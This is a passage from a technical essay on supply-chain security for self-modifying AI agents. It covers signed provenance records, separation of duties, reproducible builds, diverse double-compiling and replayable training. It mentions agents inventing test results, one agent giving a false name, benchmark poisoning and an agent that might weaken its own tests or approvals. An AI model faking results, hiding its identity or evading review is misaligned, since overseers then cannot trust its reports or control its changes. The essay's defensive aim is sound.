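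*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the flaw exposed more than 1,500 packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. Bloom tested the attack on its own package and found that the release carried a valid attestation for the attacker's repository. A check of the repository's name would have passed. GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number. The 2023 attestation for sigstore-js already included this number, but npm did not compare it.

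Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June and GitHub confirmed it three days later. On 2 October GitHub announced that unused authorisations now expire after 48 hours, and that the first successful release ties an authorisation to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub did not say whether this also applies to authorisations used before the change. Nobody knows whether attackers exploited the flaw.

Bloom also estimates that AI agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting indirect dependencies. Bloom sells protection for such machines and based the estimate on its own customers' data. Still, about 12 packages a day is too many for a developer to inspect each attestation by hand, so an agent's operator needs software that enforces the comparison before the agent can install anything. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo,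 2026) reports that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages.

### Signed records for a self-modifying agent

An operator can apply the same idea to the parts an agent changes. Prompts, tools and scaffold code are ordinary files, so existing provenance tools can cover them. For weights, OpenSSF released version 1.0 of a model signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes, either through Sigstore or with an ordinary key. A user can then detect a change to even one weight.

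Model signing shows that the files are the ones the signer approved, but it doesn't record how they were trained. A developer can sign a model that learned from poisoned data. To trace the problem, the developer also needs a record of the training data, the training code and the weights that training started from.

For each accepted self-edit, the operator could keep a signed record of this form:

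Rₜ₊₁ = sign[d(Aₜ₊₁), d(eₜ), d(Tₜ), pₜ, aₜ, d(Rₜ)]

Here d is a digest, Aₜ₊₁ is the new version of the agent, eₜ the self-edit, Tₜ the tests or benchmark used to judge it, pₜ the proposer and aₜ the people who approved it. The last term links the record to the previous one. If someone alters an old record, its digest changes and no longer matches the link in the next record.

Such a chain would have helped against part of Roesner and Kohno's attack. A doctored copy of a well-known benchmark will have a different digest from the genuine one. But if the attacker publishes a new benchmark that was malicious from the start, the digest will match and the agent will learn the flaw. Once someone discovers the poisoning, the operator can use the chain to find every version that used the benchmark and all their descendants.

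Memory is harder to cover because it changes during ordinary work. The operator could sign a snapshot of it with each new version and record which session wrote each entry. Settings files need records too. In the Red Hat attack, according to BoostSecurity, the intruder also added files that made coding tools, including Claude Code, run malicious code when someone opened the project. Provenance for the npm packages would not have covered those files.

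### Labelling changes written by an agent

Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated changes to the tool, which works only if the label is reliable. A label that the agent writes itself is weak evidence because an agent can give a false name, as Mythos 5 did when it opened accounts. The hosting platform can apply a more reliable label if the agent has its own account with limited permissions. LiteLLM's agents used an owner's token, so the platform could not have distinguished their actions from the owner's by the credential alone.

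Even a platform's label will miss code that a person copies from an agent and submits as their own. Where AI writes most of the code, as at Anthropic, reviewers also learn very little from a label that only marks code as AI-written. Recording the model version, its task, and whether a person read the result would be more useful. If the company later finds that one version was untrustworthy, it could use these records to locate that version's changes.

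### Whether a second copy counts as a second reviewer

SLSA's rules require a trusted person to be human, so a second copy of the agent does not count as one. If an agent submits a self-edit under its own account, two people have to approve it. If an engineer submits the same edit under their own name, the engineer counts as the first person, even if they barely looked at it, and only one more person has to approve it. Agents should therefore submit changes under their own accounts.

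Copies may also share blind spots, and the effect can be large. Suppose each reviewer misses a harmful edit with probability *m*, and their misses have correlation ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means they always miss the same edits. The chance that both miss it is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

If each reviewer misses 40% of harmful edits (*m* = 40%), two independent reviewers would both miss 16%. If the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.8, they would both miss about 35%, so the second reviewer adds little. Nobody has established the correlation for copies of a current model reviewing their own self-edits, but it is probably high. A copy may still be worth running to catch careless mistakes, as long as its approval does not replace a person's.

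SLSA allows an exception for a "trusted robot", automation that an organisation can permanently exempt from a rule such as two-party review. Its examples include Dependabot, which proposes updates to dependencies. The definition requires that no one acting alone can change the robot's identity or codebase. A self-modifying agent could meet this condition as long as people approve all its self-edits. If the organisation then exempted the agent's changes to its own code from review, the agent could change itself without anyone's approval and would no longer qualify. For an AI agent, the definition should also cover prompts, memory and weights, since changing any of them can change what the agent does.

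### Keeping the agent away from the tests, the approval and the builder

Separation of duties means giving different people or systems control of different steps, so that none can complete a harmful change alone. An agent that controls the tests can lower the standard its changes must meet. If it controls the approval, the review record is no longer evidence that anyone else agreed. If it controls the builder, it can produce a version that differs from the one people approved.

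The signing identity should also be kept outside the build, because the attackers who compromised TanStack took it from inside the release build. For a self-modifying agent, a separate system should build the new version, collect the test results and sign only after confirming that the required people approved that exact version.

npm has introduced a similar separation for packages. A build can submit a staged release, which a maintainer then approves with a second login factor. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced that approval is now possible only after a malware scan. BoostSecurity thinks staged publishing would have stopped the automated Red Hat releases, but projects have to choose to use it.

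Removing an agent's permissions may not be enough if the agent also writes the software that runs these checks. An agent with no access to the build server could still open an ordinary pull request that changes the server's code, and could influence later builds once someone merges it. Changes to the test, approval and build systems therefore need two human reviewers, even when they look unrelated to the agent.

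## Reproducible builds and independent recompilation

A signed build record is only as trustworthy as the service that built the software and signed the record. A user who doubts that service can ask someone else to build the same source on another machine and check whether the resulting file is identical. Under the standard definition in Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce bit-for-bit identical artifacts. The software's authors or distributors decide which parts of the environment must match, such as the compiler version.

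### Why honest builds differ

According to *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), recorded timestamps are the most common reason that two honest builds differ. The second most common is recorded build paths, which are the names of the folders that held the source. Two computers can also list the same files in a different order and so pack them into an archive differently. Some builds differ because they use random numbers, or because they run several tasks at once and the result depends on which finishes first.

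Developers can usually fix these problems by setting a standard timestamp or sorting the files. Debian packagers can also run Reproducible Builds' *strip-nondeterminism* after the build to remove differences in file order, though its developers consider it a temporary workaround.

Rebuilders compare files by their hashes, but either a new timestamp or a backdoor can cause a mismatch. Someone has to inspect how the files differ, which is practical only if mismatches are rare.

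### How often rebuilds match

When Debian's build machines produce a package, they record which other packages were installed. A program called rebuilderd uses this record to recreate the environment, rebuilds the package and compares the result with the file on Debian's download server. Five or six groups of machines do this for Debian. Levsen urged others to set up more, asking whether people wanted to put all their trust in him.

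| Software | Date | Rebuilds that matched exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release, standard PC packages | 9 May 2026 | 97.2% |
| Debian's current release, standard PC packages | 9 May 2026 | 95.6% |
| Security updates to the current release, standard PC packages | 9 May 2026 | 82.7% |
| Core packages of NixOS | 17 snapshots, 2017 to 2023 | All but one or two packages in 12 of the snapshots |
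| PyPI packages rebuilt by Google's OSS Rebuild | July 2026 | 19.1% |

For Debian's next release, the remaining 2.8% came from 512 source packages. An attacker who could choose would probably pick one of these, because people already expect them to mismatch. In May 2026, Gevers announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that Debian would keep new packages out of the next release if they were not reproducible. It would also block updates that made a reproducible package unreproducible. Gevers later added that maintainers could ask for exceptions. Older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now.

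The figures for NixOS, a Linux distribution based on the Nix package manager, come from *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025). They cover only the small set of packages that NixOS uses to build everything else, so they do not give a rate for Nix as a whole.

Google's OSS Rebuild service rebuilds other people's packages without any work from their publishers. Suozzo (2025), in *Introducing OSS Rebuild*, announced that the service had produced provenance for thousands of packages from PyPI, npm and the Rust registry. It covers only the most popular packages in each registry.

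The 19.1% understates how well OSS Rebuild works because it counts only identical files, while the service removes differences treated as harmless, such as how an archive is compressed, before comparing. The figure comes from a study of 12,180 popular PyPI releases by Dietrich and colleagues, which Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised in its July report. Using their own rules for ignoring harmless differences, they established equivalence for 78.9% of the OSS Rebuild packages built from equivalent source. Such rules make the check usable for many more packages, but a rule that ignores too much could hide an attack.

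### What a rebuild would have shown

The table assumes that an honest build of each package would have matched.

| Case | What the rebuilder starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | The stored source code | Mismatch |
| event-stream's dependency, 2018 | The dependency's public repository | Mismatch |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | The public repository | Mismatch |
| TanStack, May 2026 | The commit named in the attestation | Mismatch |
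| XZ Utils, 2024 | The release archive | Match, with the backdoor in both copies |
| A harmful change that reviewers approved | The repository | Match, with the harmful change in both copies |

TanStack's malicious packages had valid provenance, but a clean machine building the same commit would not have had the contaminated cache, so its output would have differed from the published packages. At SolarWinds, an outside rebuilder with access to Orion's closed source would have caught the substitution even if intruders had controlled all of the company's own parallel builds. The speed of the rebuild also matters, because a mismatch for LiteLLM would have protected only users who waited for the result before installing.

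The XZ Utils backdoor is harder to catch by rebuilding because Debian treated the release archive as the source. Anyone who rebuilt the package from that archive would have run the malicious script and got the same backdoored library.

Malka proposed that NixOS build XZ twice and compare the resulting libraries. The first build would use the maintainer's archive, and the second, once the other tools were available, would use the copy of the repository that GitHub generates automatically. NixOS cannot start with GitHub's copy because it lacks the ready-made build scripts, and the tool that generates them depends on XZ.

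The libraries were identical for a clean version. They were also identical for the backdoored version, because the backdoor was written to activate only in Debian and RPM package builds. When Malka changed the build to meet the backdoor's condition, the library built from the maintainer's archive was about 48 kilobytes larger than the other. The method could have caught the backdoor if Debian or Fedora had used it on their own packages, but NixOS would have missed it.

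A project can also make its archive reproducible, as PostgreSQL does, so that anyone can generate it from the repository and compare the result with the published copy. Josefsson (2025), in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, suggests publishing a recipe for deriving each archive and having people outside the project verify it. Reviewers could then focus on the code in the repository instead of generated files.

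Debian has started checking its source archives more systematically. According to a January 2026 message on one of its mailing lists, about 8% of the archives in Debian's unstable version could not be proven to match those the original projects had published. Debaudit, a service Debian announced in March, now runs this comparison. The XZ archive would probably have passed it, because the project itself had published the tampered archive.

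Rebuilders also need to know which commit a release came from. Li and colleagues studied 2,984 PyPI packages and found that version tags seemed to identify the right commit for 85% of them. For the rest, a reviewer relying on tags would have had more than 10.3 million commits to check in total. Their tool, VCAligner, matches file contents instead and cut that total to under 65,000.

### Diverse double-compiling

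Everyone who rebuilds a Debian package this way uses the same version of the compiler. If that compiler contains a backdoor like Thompson's, they will all get the same compromised file, so matching results don't show that the file is safe.

Diverse double-compiling tests a compiler using an unrelated one. Henry Spencer posted the idea in 1998. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) sets out the method's assumptions and proves that it works if they hold. Wheeler called for independent rebuilds after the SolarWinds attack.

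Let A be the suspect compiler, *s* its source code and T the independent compiler. A(*s*) means the program that A produces from *s*. The following procedure covers the simplest case, where A was built from its own source.

1. Compile *s* with A and check that the result is identical to A. This confirms that the build is repeatable, though a backdoored compiler can pass too.
2. Compile *s* with T to get a new compiler, X = T(*s*).
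3. Compile *s* again, this time with X, to get Y = X(*s*).
4. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

X will almost certainly differ from A as a file, because T and A translate source code into different machine instructions. But X should behave as *s* specifies. Wheeler compares this to using two C compilers to compile a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. The compiled files differ, but both print 4. Here the program is itself a compiler, so its output is another compiled file. X and an A with no backdoor should therefore produce the same file from *s*. If A contains a hidden backdoor, Y will not contain it, and the comparison in step 4 will fail.

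If developers built A with an older version of the compiler, step 2 uses the older version's source instead. Step 1 then repeats the original build.

The method depends on several assumptions. T must support every language feature that *s* uses, including nonstandard ones, and must not contain anything that corrupts this compilation. T can be slow, limited or even malicious in other ways. The compiler that *s* describes must always give the same output for the same input. The computer and the file comparison tool must be trustworthy for this purpose.

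A match shows that A corresponds to its source code, but someone still has to read that code to check that it is safe. A match could also be misleading if an attacker had corrupted A and T in the same way. Repeating the test with other independent compilers makes such an attack harder.

A mismatch shows only that at least one assumption was false, and the cause may be innocent. With a colleague's help, Wheeler made many attempts on GCC, a large and widely used compiler, that should have worked but didn't, before they eventually succeeded. Wheeler also tested three small compilers, one of them deliberately corrupted.

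Keeping T as a separate check forces an attacker to corrupt two compilers. Anyone who relied on T alone would be just as exposed if an attacker corrupted it, and T may also be too slow or limited for daily work.

### Starting from a seed that people can read

Diverse double-compiling requires a trustworthy compiler, T, but does not provide one. Developers of bootstrappable builds try to build every compiler from source, starting from a program small enough for a person to inspect.

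The Linux distribution Guix builds its packages starting from a 357-byte program that does little more than convert pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. The program's source code lists those same bytes as text with comments, so Guix treats the program as readable source. It builds a slightly more capable program, and the chain continues through simple assemblers and a small C compiler to GCC. More than 22,000 packages descend from the 357-byte program, according to *The Full-Source Bootstrap*. When Guix introduced this process in 2023, it still relied on a prebuilt 25-megabyte program to run the first steps.

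In August 2026, Zakaria's *A C++ toolchain from 357 bytes, in Bazel* extended a chain from the same seed to a recent version of Clang, a major C++ compiler. His automated audit found only one other program that the chain had not built, the shell that runs its commands. Zakaria used a language model to write much of the toolchain, which does not undermine the idea as long as someone reads what the model wrote.

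A compiler built this way would be a good choice for T. Using it still requires trusting the operating system, the processor, and the source code at each step.

### Rebuilding an agent's scaffold

An agent's operator can check the scaffold by ordinary rebuilding. A machine that the agent cannot reach starts from the first version, applies the approved self-edits in order, builds the result and compares its hash with that of the version in use. A mismatch could come from an unapproved edit or a file replaced during the build. The machine has to apply the recorded edits rather than have the agent write them again, because the agent would probably write something different.

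The operator also needs to keep a copy of every dependency. In another study from the July report, Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had been reproducible when F-Droid published them. About 17% no longer built, mostly because a dependency had disappeared. Of those that built, 94% still matched the published versions.

Guix can trace an agent's software back to 357 bytes that a person can read, but the agent's edits also come from a model whose weights nobody can read. The only comparable check on the weights is to repeat the training that produced them.

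### Getting the same answer from a model twice

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt even when the user fixes the random seed. One reason is that computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. Models add many numbers, and the order can depend on the hardware and the workload.

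Servers process several users' requests together in batches, and *CoRun* (2026) identifies the changing batches as a major source of this variation in the model's output. A tiny difference in a sum can change which word the model picks, which then affects the rest of the answer. *Vosti* (2026) explains that consistent arithmetic isn't enough, because the server's scheduling and stored intermediate results also have to supply the same inputs each time.

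Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, developed calculations that give the same result however requests are batched. These calculations can be slow. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server's total output fell by 56% even though only one of the 11 requests it was handling at once needed a repeatable answer. CoRun's developers argue that results can be repeatable without being completely independent of the batch, and propose a method with less overhead, based on padding and scheduling.

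With repeatable inference, an auditor could rerun a recorded prompt and confirm that the claimed model produced the recorded answer. The check would expose an altered log or a substituted model. It would not have exposed the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that invented test results, because a rerun would have produced the same invented results.

### Repeating a training run

Training is harder to repeat because a small difference in one step affects all later steps. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deterministic programs, which give the same result each time on the same machine, from reproducible ones, which give the same result on different kinds of hardware. Outside auditors usually need reproducibility, since few have the same hardware as the developer.

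One team trained a 1.61-billion-parameter model so that anyone can replay any single training step exactly, even on an ordinary computer. Their software adds numbers in a fixed order on every machine. It calculates each random number from the seed and a position, so the numbers are the same however the machines divide the work. The training data also arrive in the same order regardless of how many processors are used.

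Replaying the whole run on one machine is impractical, so Donaghy and colleagues published the data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and asked many people to verify different steps. *Verde* (2025) uses the same approach to settle disputes. Several parties do the same training, and if their results differ, they re-run only short segments to find out who was wrong. Verde's reproducible arithmetic added around 60% overhead to training a model with about a billion parameters.

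Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduce the computation needed by checking only a random sample of updates. The trainer's software signs a record of each update, with fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after, and replays the sampled updates to confirm that they follow the declared procedure. With this method, training a model with 2.02 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long. But the practical version relies on a disguised program running on the trainer's machine, and assumes that a dishonest trainer cannot copy or alter it.

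Sampling works much better against many false updates than against a few. If the system has a 5% chance of replaying each update, it would catch at least one of 60 false updates about 95% of the time, but it would catch a single false update only 5% of the time. This matters because, as Donaghy and colleagues note, a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor. If enough auditors volunteered to cover every step, they would catch isolated false updates too.

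These models are small by current standards, and *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training systems built for speed. A large developer could still use such methods internally to check that an agent had not slipped undeclared data into a training run. The methods would not detect harmful data that the developer had approved, because every auditor would reproduce the same harmful model, just as every rebuilder would have reproduced XZ's backdoor from the release archive.

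### Comparing one model's work with another's

Diverse double-compiling suggests testing an agent by giving the same task to a model from another developer and comparing the results. Long before language models, software engineers proposed a similar method called N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program to the same specification, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer.

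Differences between two models' outputs are much weaker evidence of tampering than differences between hashes. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio

P(difference | tampering) / P(difference | no tampering)

Suppose tampering always changes the result. If honest rebuilds of a package fail to match one time in 1,000, a mismatch is 1,000 times as likely with tampering as without it. But two honest coding agents will almost always write different code for the same task, so for them the ratio is close to 1 and a difference is almost no evidence of tampering.

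Wheeler's method avoids this problem because the source code determines exactly what the compiler should produce. An agent's scaffold does not fully determine the agent's output, because much of that output depends on the model. An operator who ran the same scaffold with another model would therefore have no single correct successor to compare with.

The operator could instead compare how the two agents' programs behave on the same inputs. This is more informative because two correct programs should often give the same answers even if their code differs. But it covers only the inputs someone tries. A compiler under Wheeler's test has to process only its own source code and its parent's, while a program in ordinary use may receive almost any input.

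Agreement between the two programs can also mislead. Wheeler discusses an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers independently wrote versions of the same program. When one version failed on an input, the others were more likely than chance to fail on it too, perhaps because some parts of the specification were harder than others. Wheeler argues that this weakens his method only slightly, because two compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same self-copying backdoor by accident. But the flaws that spread through Roesner and Kohno's agents were common programming mistakes, which a second model could easily make on its own.
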